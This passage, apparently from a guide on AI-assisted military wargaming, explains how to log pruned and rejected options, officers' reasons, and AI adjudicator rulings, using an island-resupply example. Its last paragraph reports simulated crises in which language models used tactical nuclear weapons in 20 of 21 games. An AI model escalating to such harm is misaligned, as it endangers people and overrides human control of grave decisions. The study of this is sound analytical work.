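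Discarded options can also expose a blind spot that a whole staff shares. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told the institution that American players, from undergraduates to senior officials, tend to open by gathering intelligence, perhaps trying something covert, and playing for time. Some of her foreign players open more aggressively. If five American staffs play the island game and none lists an early strike on Red's patrol ships, the sponsor learns something about American staffs, but only if the logs record what each staff considered.

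A staff cannot find its own blind spots by thinking harder. In a 1987 essay on war games, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (passage reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2020). He was explaining why games can produce insights that analysis and discussion cannot. An aid can help in a similar way by proposing something the staff would never have listed, as it did with the decoy plan. The aid also has blind spots, because people wrote its search rules or the texts it learned from, so an option missing from both the staff's list and the aid's may still be a good one.

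### Four ways an option can be missing

When a sponsor asks why Blue didn't do something, the answer depends on what happened to that option.

| What happened to the option | Example from the island | Who can know the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never generated | Evacuating the garrison, which neither the staff nor the aid proposed | Nobody decided against it. A developer may find a search rule that excluded it |
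| Pruned by the aid | Sending the convoy north at night | The supplier or the analyst, if the aid's log survives |
| Shown to players and rejected | The airlift | The officers who rejected it |
| Adopted and later abandoned | The convoy, in a game where Blue sailed and then turned back | The players, and the adjudicator, who knows which setbacks came from the dice |

Players can reject an option without anyone else knowing it existed. For example, a captain may think of a night convoy but keep quiet because the colonel prefers to sail by day. This is another reason to have officers write down their own options before discussion starts.

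The record of an abandoned option needs two accounts, one from the players and one from the adjudicator. Blue's players may say they gave up the convoy because the northern channel was too dangerous, when the adjudicator knows that the first ship was lost on a one-in-twenty roll. Without the adjudicator's account, the sponsor could drop a sound plan because of one unlucky roll.

When an aid shows only its top few options, the ones it pruned look as if they were never generated. Suppose it generates 2,400 plans and displays ten. A log that records only the displayed plans will list one chosen option and nine rejected ones. It will omit the night convoy, although the aid tested 31 versions of it, just as it omits the evacuation, which nobody generated. The sponsor may then conclude that neither the officers nor the software thought of sailing in the dark. If nobody generated an option, the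 sponsor needs different players or a wider search, but if the aid pruned it, someone should examine the scoring.

Before the game, analysts can check whether the AI could have recommended the option it appears to have rejected. Epstein proposes that anyone who plans to report what an AI "chose" should first show that it could have taken the other path. For the island, an engineer could enter a night convoy by hand, give it favourable conditions, and see whether it ever reaches the top ten. If it can't, analysts should not report that the aid preferred to sail by day. Epstein argues for this check but has not tested it, though it would take little work.

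### When there are too many options to read

One objection is that nobody can read 2,390 discarded plans, and the volume is a real problem. Frazer-Nash's *How large language models could change the game in battlefield simulation* (2025) describes wargame output as often impenetrable even to experienced data teams, although the company was promoting a tool for that problem. James Moorhouse, a wargaming practitioner in Australia, writes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that teams can now run a scenario thousands of times before any player sits down.

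But storing the plans is cheap, and an analyst can learn a good deal from them without reading most of them. The quickest gain comes from logging each pruning rule with the number of plans it removed:

| Pruning rule | Plans removed |
|---|---|
| Exceeded a limit on fuel, range or runway use | 1,130 |
| Nearly identical to a higher-scoring plan | 640 |
| Scored below the cut-off of 300 | 620 |

A loadmaster can confirm the limits on fuel and runway use with a few sums. The cut-off deserves more attention because it eliminated those 620 plans using a score that depends on weights and assumptions a commander might dispute.

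The analyst can estimate how common a fault is by reading a random sample of the discarded plans. If 5% of the 2,390 discarded plans were discarded by mistake, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Random sampling is much worse at finding a particular good plan. The same sample has about a 55% chance of including at least one of the 31 night convoys, and only a 2.5% chance of including a given plan that the aid generated once. The analyst can improve the odds by also reading the 20 plans that came closest to the cut-off, since a small change in score would have kept them.

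Grouping is better for finding kinds of plan. The analyst could sort the discarded plans by four features:

- transport: cargo ships, small craft or aircraft;
- approach: north, west or south;
- time: day or night;
- deception: with a decoy or without.

That makes at most 36 groups. At three minutes a plan, reading the best plan in each takes under two hours. One group holds the night convoys, so the analyst is certain to see the best of them. But this result depends on which features the analyst chooses. If the analyst had left out the time of day, the night convoys would have fallen into the same group as the daylight ones. The best plan in that group is the daylight convoy, which the staff has already seen.

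A language model could do some of the sorting. An industry panel, ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025), suggested using such models to search a game's deliberations for key moments and decisions, and building an archive of past games for later ones to draw on. This is a sensible use, but the model can also drop options, so a person should read a sample of what it left out. For AI judges, Epstein similarly recommends logging the reason for every verdict and having a human check some of them.

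A language model that writes one plan at a time leaves no discarded plans to sort, so the analyst can work only from its drafts.

Someone has to plan for discarded options to be recorded and reported. Moorhouse recalls that the data collection plan was often the first thing dropped when time ran short. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, guards against that by making the plan a formal product. The lead analyst and lead designer develop it together, test it in trial games and get the sponsor's approval before play. A sponsor who wants the discarded options should ask for them before approving the plan.

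### When the reasons come afterwards

A harder objection is that people invent reasons. After the convoy has lost a ship, an officer who supported it may sincerely remember having had doubts. A reason written down at the debriefing may therefore reflect the result more than the decision.

The main remedy is to have players write down their reasons before anyone knows the outcome. Each officer takes two minutes to note the preferred option, the reason for it, and what would change his or her mind. The facilitator collects the timestamped notes before the referee rules. What would change the officer's mind is the most useful item because the group can test it. If an officer writes "I would switch to the airlift if the fog cleared", the group can replay the turn with clear weather and see whether the officer switches.

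Officers can record their estimates of success in the same way. Epstein describes a method from Major Tom Mouat, who has run professional games for the British armed forces, in which participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates all at once. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median, so one extreme view has little effect. Mouat also records the spread. Suppose five officers put the convoy's chance of success at 30%, 40%, 60%, 60% and 90%. The median is 60%, but the sponsor should also know that two officers expected failure and another was nearly certain of success. A narrow spread does not prove that a judgement is sound. When Epstein tried the method on a panel of four AI judges, the spread did not show which rulings were fragile.

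Notes written early avoid hindsight, but they may still be dishonest. The captain who deferred to the colonel may write "weather" as her reason. Schneider's account of how records have changed suggests why. In the 1960s, stenographers recorded senior officials verbatim as they played, and readers can still see General Curtis LeMay's frustration in the Sigma games about Vietnam. Later games had no stenographers, and some of the candid remarks had embarrassed the people who made them. Most modern reports are polished summaries for the sponsor and include little of the raw material. Schelling thought games were valuable partly because people could try policies they weren't ready to propose seriously, and a log with names on it could discourage them from doing so.

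A team can help participants speak candidly by recording their roles instead of their names and keeping the raw notes separate from the sponsor's report. The analyst still needs to know who outranks whom, to notice when the other officers deferred to the colonel.

A stated reason for rejecting an option has some use even if it may not be the real one, because others can check the facts behind it. If planners write "We rejected the airlift because of fog," a weather officer can check the forecast.

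### A decision record for the island

The record below covers one decision. The middle column is the template, and the right-hand column shows how the island staff might fill it in. A scribe should be able to complete all but the last two rows within ten minutes of the decision.

| Field | What to write | Island entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | The question, and when the staff settled it | How to supply the garrison. Day three, 14:20, before the referee's ruling |
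| Options and their origin | Every option discussed, and who or what proposed it | Staff, before seeing the aid's list: convoy, night runs, airlift. Aid: decoy plan and six others |
| Choice | The option adopted | Decoy plan |
| Reasons | Each officer's note, by role | Commander: keeps loaded ships out of a channel that may be mined. Logistics officer: uses the fast craft and aircraft together |
| Rejected options | The reason for each | Convoy: no minehunter. Airlift: fog on four of six days. Night runs: no reserve if the sea is rough |
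| Reopen if | The change that would revive each rejected option | Convoy: a minehunter arrives by day six. Airlift: the runway stays open for six days. Night runs: calm seas for ten nights |
| Part the aid played | What it proposed, and what players saw before choosing | Proposed the decoy plan. Staff marked it viable before seeing that the aid ranked it first |
| System and settings | Version, weights, random settings, main assumptions | Version 4.2, 30 tonnes per vessel lost, seed 118. Red detects ships equally well by day and night |
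| Pruned options | Number, rules, and any that deserve another look | 2,390 pruned. Added next day by the analyst: night convoy, best score 294 against a cut-off of 300 |
| Abandoned later | When and why players gave up the choice, with the adjudicator's account | Left open until the game ends |

The entry for the night convoy shows how a record of discarded options can expose gaps in the aid's analysis. The aid's score, tonnes landed minus 30 for every vessel lost, has no term for surprise. Surprise could still have raised the score by reducing losses, but in the simulation, Red's patrols detected ships at the same distance at noon and at midnight. Darkness therefore had only disadvantages, such as slower unloading. After the game, the analyst reran the plan, assuming that darkness would delay Red's reaction by three hours.

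| Plan | Tonnes landed | Vessels lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight convoy | 360 | 1.2 | 360 − 36 = 324 |
| Night convoy, as the aid scored it | 330 | 1.2 | 330 − 36 = 294 |
| Night convoy, with Red's reaction delayed | 350 | 0.5 | 350 − 15 = 335 |

With the three-hour delay, the night convoy scores higher than the daylight one. It may still be a poor plan, because the delay is the analyst's guess and no Red player has had a chance to respond. The earlier assumption about detection also counted against the staff's own night runs and any other plan that relied on darkness. The analyst should therefore repeat the whole search with the new assumption before comparing the night convoy with anything else.

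The commander could have spotted the problem on day three if the screen had shown the detection assumption. None of the officers mentioned the assumption in their reasons because they didn't know about it.

### Labelling findings by their source

A report to the sponsor should state whether each finding came from the players, the aid or both. If it came from both, the report should briefly explain how. The staff and the aid each proposed a convoy, and the staff did so before seeing the aid's list, so the idea has two origins, even if both drew on the same doctrine. The aid proposed the decoy plan and the staff agreed to it, which is weaker evidence that officers would think of using a decoy themselves.

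| Finding | Source | Basis | Rerun | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convoy through the north needs a minehunter | Players | One game. The plan had no means of clearing mines | No | Moderate |
| The decoy plan usually lands all 400 tonnes in simulation | Aid | 70 of 100 runs | Yes, with new random numbers: 73 of 100 | High for the simulation, low for a real Red |
| Officers will accept a plan that risks an empty ship to protect loaded ones | Both: the aid proposed it, the staff chose it for its own reasons | One staff | No | Low |
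| A night convoy deserves a game of its own | Aid, after the analyst searched its log | One changed assumption | Once, with that change | Low as a plan, enough to justify a game |

The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub distinguishes first impressions, which are unverified observations from an initial look at the data, from findings, which are what remains after the planned analysis. The Hub shares preliminary findings with the sponsor within 48 to 72 hours and usually delivers the written report in two to four weeks, with caveats. In the early briefing, the analyst could present the night convoy only as something they had noticed. They should have repeated the search by the time of the written report.

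If an AI system adjudicated any moves, the sponsor also needs to know how it did so. Epstein measured how much this matters in an AI-refereed exercise with scripted players. In each of 378 actions, a player claimed odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so any change in outcome came from the adjudicator. Rerunning an AI judge changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust the number from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number alone. Replacing one company's model with another's added only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

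Totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 outcomes changed in one direction and 16 in the other. A sponsor who saw only the success rate would have thought the panel and the rulebook nearly agreed.

Epstein therefore recommends publishing a short adjudication statement that gives the method, how often the judge's rulings change when repeated, and the number of rulings behind each conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings. If each ruling had an independent 5% chance of changing in a rerun, the chance that at least one would change would be 54%. If each had a 15% chance, it would be 91%. One changed ruling won't always overturn a finding, but every rerun in Epstein's test altered how often that finding appeared. The preprint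 has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein measures how stable the rulings are but does not show which were correct.

Language models can also help to write the records and the report. For *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld and colleagues asked wargaming experts to compare texts by people and by a language model for tasks across the life of a game. On every task where a comparison was possible, the model's texts were at least as good. The paper recommends using such models to support wargamers and warns of the dangers of letting them make the decisions. However, the experts compared the quality of the texts, and a fluent summary of the island game could still leave out the airlift. Someone who was present should check each reason in the draft against the officers' notes, and the report should name the model that wrote the draft.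 Moorhouse points out that the practitioner, not the model, answers to the sponsor for the result.

### Grading confidence and choosing the words

A grade such as "moderate" means little unless the sponsor and the analyst have agreed what it requires. NATO's SAS-139 report on analytical wargaming offers frameworks for judging validity and evidence. The British Hub uses the Wargaming Evidence Framework Approach (wEFA) during game design to set the levels of quality, validity and confidence the sponsor needs, and again at the end to assess what the game achieved. Setting the levels first makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing a welcome result.

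Four questions from defence experimentation help an analyst choose a grade. Here they are applied to the claim that the decoy protected the loaded ships:

- Did the players really use the option? Yes, the empty ship sailed north under escort.
- Did the result differ from what happens without it? Nobody knows, because Blue played the plan once and never played the same plan without the decoy.
- Can the analyst rule out other causes? No, because Red's players may have stayed in the north for reasons of their own, and their notes would show whether they did.
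- Would the result hold in a real operation? Only if a real Red would also follow an empty ship.

A cautious analyst bases the grade on the weakest answer, so the grade here is low. The answer to the second question is the easiest to improve. The staff could replay the turn without the empty decoy ship, or simulate the plan 100 times with it and 100 times without it.

Even after all this care, the wording of a finding can mislead the sponsor. An overstated finding might read, "AI-enabled wargaming has shown that a decoy operation is the best way to supply the island." "Best" implies a comparison with every serious alternative, but the players tested only a few, and the aid pruned the night convoy on a questionable assumption. "Shown" presents one game as proof. The sentence also doesn't distinguish what the players did from what the software did.

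The evidence supports this sentence instead: "In one game, Blue supplied the island using a decoy plan that the aid proposed, and the plan also landed all 400 tonnes in 70 of 100 simulated runs that assumed Red detects ships equally well by day and night." It is longer and less exciting, but a sponsor who doubts the detection assumption will know to ask for runs that vary it.

Published results have the same problem. Panda and Reddie describe alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI after Payne's simulated nuclear crises, in which tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the 21 games. An analyst could safely tell a sponsor that three language models, playing one another, used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 simulated crises.
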